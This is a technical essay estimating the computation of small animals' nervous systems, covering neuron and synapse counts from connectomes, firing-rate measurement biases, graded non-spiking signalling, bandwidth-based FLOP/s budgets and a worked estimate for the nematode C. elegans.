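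Other members of the same insect order lie well outside it. *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains* (Stolte, 2021) reports about 90,000 brain cells for a desert harvester ant. Gronenberg suggests that ants need so few because they don't fly and have less visual information to process. *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling* (Barrett and Godfrey, 2026) reports an average of 1.44 million brain cells in females of the solitary desert bee *Centris pallida*, about 60% more than the 0.89 million in males.

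Most neuron counts for vertebrates come from dissolving brains, since vertebrate brains are mostly too large to trace in full. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons*, found an average of 4.3 million neurons in the brains of adult female guppies, and a range of 3.35 to 5.73 million. The cerebellum contained 40% of the neurons but made up 10% of the brain's mass. Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, report 70 million neurons for the mouse, citing a 2006 count by Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues.

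Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022) counted neurons in 107 reptile species in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*. Among squamates (lizards and snakes), the 3.9-kilogram Asian water monitor had the most, with 78 million, slightly more than a mouse's 70 million. The study found that mammals have, on average, about 20 times as many neurons as expected for a reptile of the same body mass. Dividing the mouse's 70 million by 20 gives a rough average of 3.5 million for a mouse-sized lizard, though a particular species could differ from it severalfold.

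Brain weight is an unreliable substitute for a neuron count, even within a species. In Marhounová's study, guppies bred for large brains had brains 15.4% heavier than those bred for small brains, and 11.9% more neurons. But among the 19 male mice compared in *When larger brains do not have more neurons*, those with more cells had smaller cells, so a heavier brain did not mean more neurons.

Larval zebrafish are small enough for electron microscopy. The usual figure for a larva about a week old is 100,000 neurons. In 2025, Petkova and colleagues released a map of a seven-day-old larva that contains more than 180,000 cell bodies and about 30 million synapses. The map includes the front of the spinal cord, and some of the cell bodies are not neurons. Adults have many more neurons, so an estimate for zebrafish has to state the age.

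### Synapses and connections

A connection is a pair of neurons joined in a given direction by one or more synapses. In 2011 Varshney and colleagues published a revised wiring diagram of *C. elegans* with 6,393 chemical synapses between neurons, which formed only 2,194 connections. The diagram also had 1,410 synapses from neurons onto muscles and 890 gap junctions. The figure of "about 7,000 connections" given for the worm is therefore a count of synapses, and it overstates the number of connections about threefold.

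The worm's synapse count also depends on its age. Witvliet and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the brains of eight genetically identical worms at different stages. The number of synapses in the brain grew from about 1,300 at hatching to about 8,000 in adults, although most of the neurons were there from the start. The wiring also differed between individuals, so even this animal has no single correct count.

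The gap between synapses and connections is wider in the fly. FlyWire has 54.5 million synapses between its traced neurons but only 2.7 million connections, partly because Dorkenwald and colleagues ignore any connection with fewer than five synapses. The software sometimes detects a synapse that isn't there, but five false detections between the same two neurons are unlikely. The threshold also removes real but weak connections. Berg and colleagues report 25.6 million connections in the male fly, or about 154 outgoing connections per neuron, compared with 20 in FlyWire.

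Whether to budget by connections or by synapses depends on how the program represents a neuron. If it treats the receiving neuron as a single point, it can add up all the synapses in a connection beforehand and store one weight. A spike then takes one addition per connection, even if the connection has 100 synapses. A program that models separate branches of the receiving neuron has to keep synapses on different branches apart, so the number of additions per spike is closer to the number of synapses. Multiplying the number of connections by the number of synapses per connection gives a synapse count, and treating it as a connection count would count the same signalling twice.

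### One sender, several receivers

At a typical mammalian synapse, one release site faces one receiving neuron. In insects, one release site usually faces several receiving sites, which can belong to different neurons. Anatomists call such a synapse polyadic. FlyWire counts each pairing of a release site with a receiving site as a separate synapse.

Berg and colleagues report 46 million release sites and 312 million receiving sites in the male fly, or nearly seven receiving sites per release site. A count of "synapses" could reasonably mean either. Receiving sites are a better basis for an event-based budget, because one release can change the voltage of several neurons and the program has to update each of them. Counting release sites instead would lower the budget by a factor of about seven.

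If each receiving site counts as one synapse, the male fly has about 1,900 synapses per neuron, within the range of 1,000 to 10,000 that Carlsmith uses for people. The worm has about 21. Dorkenwald and colleagues found 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre in the fly, compared with less than one in mammalian cortex.

### Synapses with no owner

The commonly cited figure of about 50 million synapses for the adult fly includes only those with a traced neuron on both sides. Dorkenwald and colleagues detected about 130 million in total, and could attach 93.7% of the sending sides to a traced neuron but only 44.7% of the receiving sides. Most receiving sites are on thin twigs, which tracing software easily fails to connect to the rest of the neuron, and nobody has had time to reattach them all. The excluded synapses are real, so 130 million is the better number for estimating how much signalling goes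 on in the brain.

Other fly connectomes have the same gap. In the male, about 125 million of the 312 million synapses (40.1%) have a traced neuron at both ends. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps a female's brain and nerve cord and identifies both partners for 18% of synapses. A simulation that uses only synapses with both partners identified gives its neurons far less input than the animal's neurons receive, unless the modeller scales up the weights.

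About 82% of the synapses that Berg and colleagues' software detected were real, and it found about 81% of those present. The two errors nearly cancel. Of the 312 million synapses detected, 82% is 256 million, and if that is 81% of the true total, the total is about 316 million. In the female, the corresponding figures are 87% and 78%, so the same correction would raise the detected total by about 12%.

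These errors are too small to explain why the male has more than twice as many synapses as FlyWire. The images of the male include the nerve cord, but the cord has only about 20,000 neurons, compared with 140,000 in the brain. Differences in image quality and detection software probably account for much of the rest. Until somebody runs the same software on both sets of images, a reasonable range for the adult fly is 130 million synapses (for the brain alone) to 320 million.

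### Missing parts of the nervous system

A published count often covers only part of the animal. An earlier fly connectome, the "hemibrain" of 2020, covered a large part of the central brain but left out most of the optic lobes. Pipkin (2020), in *Mapping the mind of a fly*, put it at over 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues count around 20,000 neurons and 14 million synapses, because they exclude neurons cut off at the edge of the imaged block.

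The optic lobes hold a larger share of the fly brain's neurons than of its synapses. Of the 118,501 neurons that lie entirely within the FlyWire brain, 77,536 (65%) are in the optic lobes and the small ganglia behind the fly's simple eyes. But optic lobe neurons are short, and the lobes contain only about 41% of the brain's synapses. Leaving out the lobes would therefore reduce an estimate of the brain's computation by about two thirds if neuron updates dominate the estimate, but by less than half if synapses do.

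The nerve cord's share of the nervous system varies between animals. According to Dorkenwald and colleagues, neurons that lie wholly inside the brain make up three quarters of the adult fly's nervous system, a quarter to a third of the fly larva's, and 8% to 15% of the worm's. The familiar figure of about 3,000 neurons for the larva covers only its brain, so the whole larva has several thousand more. The figure of 302 neurons for *C. elegans* covers the whole animal, but Varshney and colleagues' wiring diagram includes only 279 of them, omitting the 20 that control the worm's throat and three without synapses. The guppy and mouse figures exclude the spinal cord.

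Connectomes also change after publication. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* uses a version of FlyWire with 127,978 neurons, and the later version has 139,255. Most of the added neurons were photoreceptors, and the number of connections grew by only 3%, compared with 9% for neurons. The number of cells of a particular type can differ more than this between animals. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes reveals principles of circuit stereotypy and variation* reports that the most common type of cell in the mushroom body is almost twice as numerous in FlyWire as in the hemibrain.

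Even a complete count of neurons may not give the number of computing units. Some large fly neurons have several compartments that work partly independently. One, a visual neuron called CT1, receives input from 5,080 neurons and sends output to 6,399. Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that it might be better to treat such a cell as many smaller nodes. The FlyWire map also omits gap junctions, because its images are not sharp enough to show them.

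### Counts to use

The table gives current figures for the animals in the estimates below. The ant figure counts all brain cells, including the minority that are not neurons.

| Animal and part | Neurons | Chemical synapses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, adult, whole animal | 302 | 6,393 between neurons (2,194 connections) | Varshney and colleagues, 2011 |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 3,016 | 548,000 | Winding and colleagues, 2023 |
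| Adult fruit fly, brain | 139,255 | about 130 million, of which 54.5 million have both ends traced | Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024 |
| Adult fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 312 million | Berg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Mosquito, brain | 218,000 to 226,000, probably too high | no count | Raji and Potter, 2021 |
| Desert harvester ant, brain | about 90,000 cells | no count | Stolte, 2021 |
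| Honeybee worker, brain | 550,000 to 850,000 | no count | low end from Godfrey and colleagues, 2021; high end from older section counts |
| Larval zebrafish, brain | about 100,000 | about 30 million, including front of spinal cord | synapses from Petkova and colleagues, 2025 |
| Guppy, adult female, brain | 4.3 million | no count | Marhounová and colleagues, 2019 |
| Mouse-sized lizard, brain | about 3.5 million, by scaling | no count | scaled from Kverková and colleagues, 2022 |
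| Mouse, brain | about 70 million | roughly 1e11, by scaling | neurons from Haspel and colleagues, 2023 |

The mouse's synapse count is extrapolated from a small sample of its brain. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which contained some 520 million synapses. A mouse brain has a volume of roughly 400 cubic millimetres, so it would have about 2e11 synapses if they were as dense everywhere as in the sample. The total is probably lower, because parts of the brain consist mostly of fibres with few synapses. A total near 1e11 would mean an average of about 1,400 synapses per neuron.

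The table lacks amphibians. Kverková and colleagues noted in 2022 that neuron counts existed for only two amphibian species and two very small fish. *Investigating Neotenic and Metamorphic Axolotl Brain Complexity* has since added a count of about 147,000 to 171,000 neurons for the telencephalon, one part of the brain, in the axolotl, a salamander. The guppy, though much lighter, has 633,000 neurons in the same region.

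### Firing rates in insects, fish and mice

Estimating an animal's neural computation per second requires the firing rate averaged over all its neurons and over its normal activity. But experimenters usually record from a few neurons of a chosen type, often while the animal is restrained and receiving a stimulus.

Firing rates can vary widely within one pathway, as they do in the insect sense of smell. Receptor neurons on a fruit fly's antenna typically fire a few to a few tens of spikes per second at rest, and a strong odour can push some of them above 200. Their signals go to projection neurons, which pass them on to the Kenyon cells. In locusts, Perez-Orive and colleagues (2002) found that projection neurons fired around four spikes per second at rest, whereas Kenyon cells averaged about 0.025, or one spike every 40 seconds. A Kenyon cell that responded to an odour usually fired only a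 couple of spikes. In fruit flies, any one odour activates only about 5% to 10% of the Kenyon cells.

Kenyon cells rarely fire, so they lower an animal's average firing rate more when they make up a larger share of its neurons. They are more than 40% of the honeybee's neurons but no more than 4% of the fruit fly's. If Kenyon cells fire at the locust rate and all other neurons fire five times a second, the average is about 3 spikes per second in the honeybee and 4.8 in the fruit fly. The rate of five is an assumption, and many neurons in the insect visual system don't spike at all, so they have no firing rate to include in the average.

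In larval zebrafish, electrode recordings cover only a few kinds of cell. The Mauthner cells, a pair of large neurons in the hindbrain, are normally silent, and a single spike in one of them can start an escape turn. Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, fire continually at several spikes per second or more. Neither type is typical of the brain's 100,000 neurons. Nearly everything known about the activity of the rest comes from calcium imaging, which does not give spike counts.

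Experimenters have recorded far more neurons in mice. In the upper layers of the cortex, excitatory neurons often average less than one spike per second in recordings that do not rely on spikes to find cells, as Barth and Poulet described in a 2012 review. Surveys with electrodes placed between cells tend to give averages of several spikes per second. Outside the cortex, Purkinje cells commonly fire 50 or more times a second.

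The mouse's average firing rate depends mostly on the granule cells of the cerebellum. The cerebellum has about 42 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons, and nearly all of them are granule cells. These cells tend to fire rarely at rest and in bursts when the animal moves, so the average for the whole brain probably changes a good deal between a sleeping mouse and a running one. They are also tiny and tightly packed, so electrodes placed between cells seldom record a single one, and the data on their firing rates are some of the poorest for any cells in the brain.

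### Why electrodes overestimate the average

An electrode placed between neurons detects the small voltage change that each nearby spike produces. Software then sorts the spikes by shape and assigns each group to one neuron. This method misses neurons that stay silent during the session, and it can miss those that fire only a handful of spikes, which may be too few to form a recognisable group. The average firing rate therefore covers only the neurons that were active enough to detect.

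Suppose an electrode is near ten neurons, two firing at 5 spikes per second and eight at 0.05. Their true average is 1.04 spikes per second, but if the software finds only the two active cells, the experimenter will report an average of 5, almost five times the true value. György Buzsáki estimated in 2004 that an electrode in rat cortex could in principle detect spikes from about 1,000 neurons. In practice, researchers can normally separate only a small fraction of them, partly because some are silent and others produce spikes that look too much alike.

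A glass pipette sealed onto a single cell can record from it whether or not it fires, because the experimenter finds the cell by touch. The method is biased towards large cells and yields only a few neurons per animal. In insects, it also usually requires opening the head and removing the sheath around the brain, which may change how the neurons fire.

### Why calcium imaging does not count spikes

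Experimenters can breed animals whose neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium. Calcium enters a neuron when it spikes, so experimenters can record activity by filming the brain through a microscope. The film shows silent cells as well as active ones, which removes the main bias of electrodes. Larval zebrafish are transparent, so most of the brain can be filmed at once.

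This method is too slow to separate spikes that come close together. A spike lasts about a millisecond, but the glow can take from a few tenths of a second to more than a second to fade. Scanning a whole brain adds more delay. In 2013, Ahrens and colleagues imaged about 80% of the neurons in the larval zebrafish brain, and each complete scan took 1.3 seconds. A neuron could fire once or ten times between two scans, and the images would show only that it had become brighter.

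In calcium imaging, brightness can't be converted into spikes with one fixed factor. Cells make different amounts of the fluorescent protein, the glow does not rise in proportion to the number of spikes, and a single spike may be too faint to separate from noise. Calcium can also enter a neuron without a spike. Software can estimate a spike train from the recording, but the result is in arbitrary units unless the same type of cell has been imaged and recorded with an electrode at the same time. Calcium imaging is therefore good evidence of which neurons are active and when, but weak evidence of how many spikes they fire, which is the number required for an event-based budget.

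### Body temperature

A mouse keeps its brain near 37 °C. Worms, fish, lizards and most insects are about as warm as their surroundings, and their neurons work faster when it is warmer, because ion channels open and close more quickly. Physiologists describe the effect with a number called Q10, the factor by which a rate rises when the temperature rises by 10 °C:

rate at T2 = rate at T1 × Q10^((T2 − T1)/10).

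In 2010, Tang and colleagues warmed the crab stomach circuit from 7 to 23 °C, and its rhythm became about four times as fast. This is a Q10 of 2.4, meaning that the rate rises 2.4-fold for every 10 °C of warming. If a fruit fly's neurons responded in the same way, they would fire 3.7 times as fast at 30 °C as at 15 °C, and a fly can live at both temperatures. Not every neuron will follow this rule, because a neuron's rate depends on its input as well as on its own channels. Warming can also make spikes smaller or shorter.

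Temperature can bias a comparison between species even when each recording is accurate. Laboratories usually keep *C. elegans* at about 20 °C and zebrafish at 28.5 °C, and they often record from insects at room temperature. A honeybee warms itself with its flight muscles, so its brain may be much warmer in flight than on a laboratory bench. If firing rates increase 2.4-fold for every 10 °C of warming (a Q10 of 2.4), a recording made 10 °C too cold would understate the firing rate by more than half.

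A reasonable range for the average firing rate of spiking neurons in these animals is 0.1 to 10 spikes per second. The average would be near the low end if a large majority of cells were nearly silent, and near the high end in a warm, active animal with few such cells. Carlsmith's range for humans, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, is based on an energy limit that nobody has shown to hold for flies.

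## Budgeting for neurons that signal without spikes

An event-based budget assigns no computation to a neuron that never spikes, because its firing rate is zero. Zanichelli and colleagues note that only a few of the neurons in *C. elegans* are thought to spike, so such a budget would assign almost no computation to an animal that finds food, learns and avoids danger. Cotra's estimate of 1e4 FLOP/s avoids this result only because it implies about one event per synapse per second.

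### How a graded potential releases transmitter

A neuron stores its neurotransmitter in small packets called vesicles, which fuse with the cell's outer membrane and empty when calcium enters. A spike lets calcium in briefly and produces one burst of release. In many graded neurons, some calcium channels are open even at rest, so vesicles fuse all the time. A rise in voltage opens more channels and speeds up release, and a fall slows it. The receiving neuron's voltage follows these changes continuously.

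*Synaptic Vesicle Endocytosis in Different Model Systems* gives about 300 vesicles per terminal for the worm's synapses onto muscle. During sporadic activity, each active zone (the patch of membrane where vesicles fuse) releases one or two vesicles per second. A strong stimulus releases about 12. According to *Information processing by graded-potential transmission through tonically active synapses* (1996), synapses that release vesicles continuously at high rates need several active zones, ribbon-shaped structures, and L-type calcium channels.

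Synapses differ even within the worm. *Diverse modes of synaptic signaling, regulation, and plasticity* (Ventimiglia and Bargmann, 2017) compares two of its sensory neurons. AWC releases transmitter steadily, while ASH releases it mainly in response to a stimulus. A model that gives every synapse the same resting release would misrepresent one of them.

A graded voltage fades as it spreads along a fibre, whereas a spike renews itself. Graded signals therefore suit short distances, and a worm is only a millimetre long. The worm also lacks the genes for the voltage-gated sodium channels that produce spikes in most animals. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020*, Larson points out that important signalling happens at the worm's chemical synapses without spikes.

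Insects use graded signals too, especially for vision. Their photoreceptors turn light into a graded voltage and pass it to large monopolar cells, which also respond without spikes. In locusts, cells called L-neurons carry graded signals from the simple eyes to the brain. *Signal processing in a simple visual system* (2002) reports that the signals lose little strength on the way, and that L-neurons have the widest axons of any neurons carrying information into the locust brain. L-neurons release transmitter continually in darkness, according to *Structural Organization of the Presynaptic Density at Identified Synapses*.

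Other non-spiking cells sit deeper in the insect nervous system. In the 1970s Burrows and Siegler found local interneurons in the locust's thorax that control leg motor neurons through graded release of neurotransmitter. *Task-specific roles of local interneurons for inter- and intraglomerular signaling* describes two types of neuron in the antennal lobe, the first smell centre of the insect brain. One type spikes in response to an odour, and the other produces only a graded change in voltage.

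In vertebrates, the best-known examples are in the retina, where rods, cones, and most of the bipolar cells they feed signal with graded potentials. Some bipolar cells do spike, but not reliably. *Spikes in Retinal Bipolar Cells Phase-Lock to Visual Stimuli with Millisecond Precision* tested eight of them with a light flickering faster than 15 times a second, and each cycle triggered a spike only about 15% of the time.

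### The worm neurons that spike

Biologists long believed that worm neurons did not fire true spikes. Liu and colleagues reported the first clear exception in *C. elegans AWA Olfactory Neurons Fire Calcium-Mediated All-or-None Action Potentials* (2018). When they passed current into AWA, a neuron that detects smells, it produced all-or-none pulses. Calcium channels start these pulses and potassium channels end them, so the worm does not need sodium channels to spike.

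Several other cells show similar behaviour. In earlier experiments, injecting current into RMD neurons had produced all-or-none responses. In *Active propagation of dendritic electrical signals in C. elegans* (2019), Shindou, Ochi-Shindou and colleagues puffed salt solutions at the worm's nose while recording from the taste neuron ASEL. Stronger solutions triggered a response more often, but its size stayed about the same.

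Jiang, Su and colleagues (2022), in *C. elegans enteric motor neurons fire synchronized action potentials*, found that AVL and DVB also spike. These two motor neurons help the worm expel its gut contents about every 45 seconds. A spike in AVL appears to travel along the body and trigger one in DVB through a gap junction. Each spike lasts nearly 0.4 seconds, hundreds of times as long as a typical mammalian spike. None of the other cells they tested, including several kinds of motor neuron, fired spikes. In a later study, *All-optical closed-loop voltage clamp for precise control of muscles and neurons*, voltage imaging of DVB showed pulses lasting about half a second every 40 to 50 seconds.

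These discoveries do little to make the event-based formula more accurate. A neuron that spikes every 45 seconds delivers about 0.02 spikes per second to each of its synapses, so the formula still assigns it almost no computation. Treating a 0.4-second pulse as an instantaneous event would also be a poor approximation, since transmitter release may rise and fall during the pulse.

### How much information graded signals carry

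Fly eyes provide the best evidence that graded neurons do substantial work. The usual measure is the information rate, in bits per second, where one bit distinguishes two equally likely possibilities. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, explain how to obtain it. They put a fine electrode into a photoreceptor of a living fly and repeated the same random flicker, 50 times in one of their examples. The average response is the signal. Subtracting it from each individual response leaves the noise. They then worked out how much power the signal and the noise have at each frequency, S(f) and N(f), and applied Shannon's formula:

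information rate = ∫ log2(1 + S(f)/N(f)) df.

A frequency band one hertz wide adds one bit per second if the signal and noise in it have equal power, and about ten if the signal has 1,000 times the power of the noise. The formula requires both signal and noise to be normally distributed, as they were in these recordings.

*The rate of information transfer at graded-potential synapses* (de Ruyter van Steveninck and Laughlin, 1996) applied this approach to both sides of the synapse in the blowfly. A photoreceptor carried about 1,000 bits per second, and the large monopolar cell receiving its signal carried about 1,650. The large monopolar cell can carry more than a single photoreceptor because it receives input from six of them, and adding their signals averages out some of the noise.

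Niven and colleagues compared photoreceptors from four fly species in bright light. The cells carried about 200 bits per second in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, 510 in a related species, 955 in the blowfly and 1,130 in the fleshfly. The fruit fly's cells were slower and noisier. They carried very little information above 100 Hz, whereas the fleshfly's carried almost half of theirs between 100 and 300 Hz.

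Tests with random flicker may underestimate how much information these cells can carry. A flying insect turns in quick jerks, so its eyes receive bursts of bright and dark. Mansour, Takalo and colleagues (2026) showed houseflies light that imitated these bursts, in *Synaptic high-frequency jumping synchronises vision to high-speed behaviour*. Photoreceptors reached 1,200 to 2,500 bits per second, compared with 600 to 1,000 for random flicker, and monopolar cells reached 2,500 to 4,100. The 4,100 figure comes from a single male fly.

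Some graded synapses are slower. Simmons and De Ruyter Van Steveninck (2005) measured up to 450 bits per second at a graded synapse in the locust, which they considered enough to transmit natural changes in illumination.

Measuring information in a spike train takes a different method. Strong, Koberle and colleagues (1996), in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, calculated it from the timing of the spikes alone. They measured how varied the spike patterns were overall and subtracted the variety that remained when the same stimulus was repeated. Rates for spiking neurons tend to be lower than those for fly photoreceptors, but they can still be high. French and Torkkeli measured 500 bits per second in a cockroach touch neuron in *Information transmission at 500 bits/s by action potentials in a mechanosensory neuron*.

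Graded and spiking signals are easier to compare within one type of cell, because different cells in different animals vary in many other ways. *The efficiency of sensory information coding by mechanoreceptor neurons* (1997) found a capacity of more than 2,000 bits per second in the cell's graded voltage, but only about 200 after the cell converted that voltage into spikes. *Consequences of Converting Graded to Action Potentials upon Neural Information Coding* simulated a spiking model and a graded one with the same 300 Hz random input, and the graded model carried several times as much information.

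There seem to be no comparable measurements for the worm. The fly results show that neurons can signal at high rates without spikes, but they do not show that a worm's neurons are nearly as fast.

### Replacing the firing rate with bandwidth

A program that simulates a graded synapse has to check the sender's voltage often enough to catch its changes. The sampling theorem gives the minimum. If a signal contains no frequencies above B hertz, then 2B evenly spaced samples per second are enough to determine it. With fewer samples, a fast oscillation can look exactly like a slow one. The highest frequency, B, is the signal's bandwidth here, and the budget becomes

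FLOP/s = synapses × update rate × FLOPs per update, where update rate ≥ 2B.

This budget has the same form as the event-based one but uses the update rate instead of the firing rate. If the sending neuron has a bandwidth of 0.5 Hz, the synapse needs at least one update per second, the same number as a synapse that receives one spike per second.

*Model cerebellar granule cells can faithfully transmit modulated firing rate signals* found a similar rule for spiking cells. A model neuron could transmit a varying signal if its firing rate was at least twice the signal's highest frequency, or 40 spikes per second for a 20 Hz signal. Lower rates could be adequate when a population of neurons transmitted the signal together.

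Each update takes at least two FLOPs, one more than adding a weight for a spike. Graded release can take any value, so the program has to multiply the weight by the amount released and then add the result. Converting the sender's voltage into an amount released might take another ten FLOPs, but the program can do that once per neuron if all the neuron's synapses respond to voltage in the same way.

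The current through a synapse also depends on the receiving neuron's voltage, V. A common model gives this current as g × (E − V), where g is how far the transmitter opens the receiving channels and E is the voltage towards which they push the cell. The total over all of a neuron's synapses is Σ(g × E) − V × Σg, so the program can keep the two sums for each neuron and multiply by V once. This keeps the work per synapse to about two to four FLOPs.

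In practice the update rate should be higher than 2B. Real signals have no sharp upper limit, and the theorem's reconstruction uses later samples as well as earlier ones, while a running simulation has only the earlier ones. Synapses can also create frequencies that their input lacked. In Mansour and colleagues' model of the housefly, the combined signal from six photoreceptors is too large for the synapse, which cuts off the peaks and produces a squarer wave with sharp edges. In the recordings, monopolar cells followed signals up to about 1,000 Hz, although the photoreceptors' own limit was about 440 Hz.

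One advantage of graded signals over spikes is that they are usually less sensitive to small timing errors in a simulation. Carlsmith cites a study in which networks of integrate-and-fire neurons needed time steps as short as 0.001 milliseconds to synchronise correctly under standard methods. A small timing error can change when a neuron in such a network crosses its threshold, whereas in a graded neuron without a threshold it usually causes only a small voltage error.

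### A worm neuron and a fly photoreceptor

The bandwidth of the worm's neurons has to be estimated indirectly. A smooth pulse 0.4 seconds wide, like the spikes of AVL and DVB, has nearly all its power below about 3 Hz. Many responses are slower. In *Reliability of an interneuron response depends on an integrated sensory state*, AWA's calcium response to a strong odour rose quickly and faded within ten seconds.

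The cell's electrical properties suggest a higher limit. Shindou and colleagues measured a resistance of 2.2 billion ohms in ASEL. A cell that small might have 100 square micrometres of membrane, which would have a capacitance of about 1 picofarad. Multiplying the resistance by the capacitance gives a time constant of 2.2 milliseconds, the time the voltage takes to move about two thirds of the way to a new level. Such a membrane passes frequencies up to about 70 Hz and increasingly weakens those above. The worm may never use frequencies that high, but 3 Hz and 70 Hz are reasonable low and high cases.

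Mansour and colleagues measured bandwidths directly in flies, counting the frequencies at which the signal was stronger than the noise. Fruit fly photoreceptors reached about 72 Hz with slow bursts of light, and housefly photoreceptors up to about 440 Hz with faster ones. Anatomists have counted roughly 50 release sites on a fruit fly photoreceptor and 200 on a housefly's, each usually facing four receiving sites. The table uses two FLOPs per update and, for the worm neuron, 21 synapses, the average per neuron in that animal.

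| Sending neuron | Bandwidth | Minimum updates per second | Receiving sites | FLOP/s for its synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm neuron, low case | 3 Hz | 6 | 21 | 250 |
| Worm neuron, high case | 70 Hz | 140 | 21 | 5,900 |
| Fruit fly photoreceptor | 72 Hz | 144 | 200 | 58,000 |
| Housefly photoreceptor | 440 Hz | 880 | 800 | 1.4 million |

The housefly photoreceptor needs about 5,600 times as much computation as the slow worm neuron. Its higher bandwidth accounts for a factor of about 150, and its larger number of receiving sites accounts for the remaining factor of 38. Applying one animal's per-synapse figure to the other would leave out the bandwidth factor.

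These figures count every receiving site separately, but the housefly photoreceptor's 800 receiving sites belong to only a few cells. If we assign one weight to each connection and assume eight receiving cells, the photoreceptor's figure would fall a hundredfold, to 14,000 FLOP/s. The worm's figure would fall much less, because its connections average about three synapses each.

The usual time step of 1 millisecond gives 1,000 updates per second. That is slightly above the minimum for a housefly photoreceptor but only half the minimum for a monopolar cell at 1,000 Hz. For the slow worm neuron, it is about 170 times the minimum and raises the synaptic budget from 250 to 42,000 FLOP/s.

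The neuron also needs its own updates. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* approximates the RMD neuron with a cubic function of voltage that crosses zero at −70, −60 and −50 millivolts. The cell settles at either −70 or −50, depending on which side of −60 it starts. Evaluating this function takes about ten FLOPs per step, compared with 42 for the neuron's 21 synapses. If the program updates neurons and synapses equally often, the synapses account for most of the computation at any update rate. In an event-based budget for the same animal, the neuron models account for nearly all of it.

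A cubic function may be too simple. Nicoletti, Chiodo and colleagues (2024) modelled the electrical properties of worm neurons in detail, aiming to reproduce a mixture of graded, two-state and spiking responses (*Biophysical modeling of the whole-cell dynamics of C. elegans motor and interneurons*). Larson doubts that very simple neuron models will be enough to explain how the worm processes information, and his project uses models of roughly Hodgkin-Huxley complexity with some additions. At 120 FLOPs per step, a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron would take about three times as much computation as its 21 synapses.

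### What noise implies about precision

Noise limits how finely a program needs to represent a graded signal. Simmons and De Ruyter Van Steveninck found that the locust synapse could transmit about 20 distinguishable levels, which takes 4.3 bits. Housefly photoreceptors are more precise, with signal power up to about 2,000 times the noise power at their best frequencies, or 5.5 bits per sample by Shannon's formula. Averaged over the whole bandwidth, they transmit only 2.8 bits per sample (2,500 bits per second at 880 samples per second). An 8-bit number distinguishes 256 levels, so it should be enough for any of these signals.

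Updating a running total can require more precision than transmitting it. If a voltage drifts across its range over ten seconds and the program updates it 1,000 times a second, each step changes it by one part in 10,000. With 8-bit numbers, each change would round to zero and the voltage would never move. At ten updates per second, each step is one part in 100, which 8 bits can represent. Updating less often therefore reduces the precision needed as well as the number of operations.

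The amount of noise at a worm synapse is uncertain. If an active zone releases 1.5 vesicles per second at random, the count in any one second has a standard deviation of about 1.2, nearly as large as the average. A doubling of the release rate would be hard to detect from one such synapse. But some graded synapses are much more regular. The noise at the locust synapse stays constant across its operating range, which random release of single vesicles would not produce. *A heterogeneous population code at the first synapse of vision* found that release from vertebrate cones varied ten times less than a random process would.

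Carlsmith reports that several experts thought noise in the brain might set an upper bound on its computation, but he did not know how to find that bound. Noise limits the useful bandwidth and precision of a single graded synapse, but not the number of steps needed to calculate the signal it transmits. The bandwidth limit is also not strict, because a receiving cell that averages many inputs can recover a signal too weak to detect in any one of them.

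### Why bits per second are not FLOP/s

A photoreceptor's information rate of 1,000 bits per second can't be converted directly into a computing budget, because it measures how well someone could infer the stimulus from the cell's voltage, not how much the cell computes. A copper wire can carry millions of bits per second without computing anything, and a neuron that signals only whether to flee may need a large calculation to produce that single bit.

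The information rate also depends on the stimulus. In very dim light, the four species that Niven and colleagues tested had almost identical rates, because the random arrival of photons limited them all. In daylight, their rates differed more than fivefold. A simulation with fixed time steps would perform the same number of operations per second in both conditions.

In the mechanoreceptor experiment, converting the graded voltage into spikes reduced the information rate about tenfold, but simulating those spikes with a Hodgkin-Huxley model takes more computation because it requires extra equations. Information rates are useful for choosing a bandwidth and a precision, but estimating the FLOPs per update requires a model of what the synapse and the neuron do.

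### Cheaper updates for slow signals

A program could save work by checking each neuron's voltage regularly but updating its outgoing synapses only when the voltage has changed by more than the noise. A neuron at rest would then need almost no synaptic computation, much like a silent neuron in an event-based budget.

Updating a synapse only when its input changes works well only for signals that are still most of the time. Suppose a synapse has 20 distinguishable levels and its sender's voltage swings across the full range and back once a second. The voltage crosses 38 boundaries between levels, so the program makes 38 updates per second, whereas the sampling theorem requires only slightly more than two. In this example, updating on change saves work if the neuron is active less than about 5% of the time.

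Another option is to budget computation for each vesicle released. At the worm's resting rate of one or two vesicles per active zone per second, this gives about as many events as Cotra's nematode figure implies, although she does not make this argument. The program would also have to track each sending neuron's voltage and draw random release times. This method saves less computation when the animal is active, because a strong stimulus can release a dozen vesicles at once. It saves none at synapses like the locust's, where so many vesicles fuse that Simmons and De Ruyter Van Steveninck could not distinguish the effect of any single one.

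A program may have to use short time steps even when a neuron's signal is slow. If the neuron's time constant is 2.2 milliseconds, the simplest step-by-step method becomes unstable with steps longer than about 4.4 milliseconds, so the program needs at least 230 updates per second. The program can avoid this by assuming that the voltage has settled and calculating its final value directly, which is a good approximation if the neuron's inputs change over hundreds of milliseconds. Gap junctions make this calculation harder because each neuron's final voltage then depends on its neighbours' voltages, and the program has to solve for all the connected neurons together.

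## Worked estimate for the nematode C. elegans

The smallest estimate for *C. elegans* is based on one FLOP per second for each chemical synapse. Varshney and colleagues' wiring diagram has 6,393 of these synapses between neurons, or 7,803 including those onto muscles, so the total is about 7e3 FLOP/s. A program that stores one weight per connection would need only 2,194 FLOP/s, at one FLOP per second for each connection.

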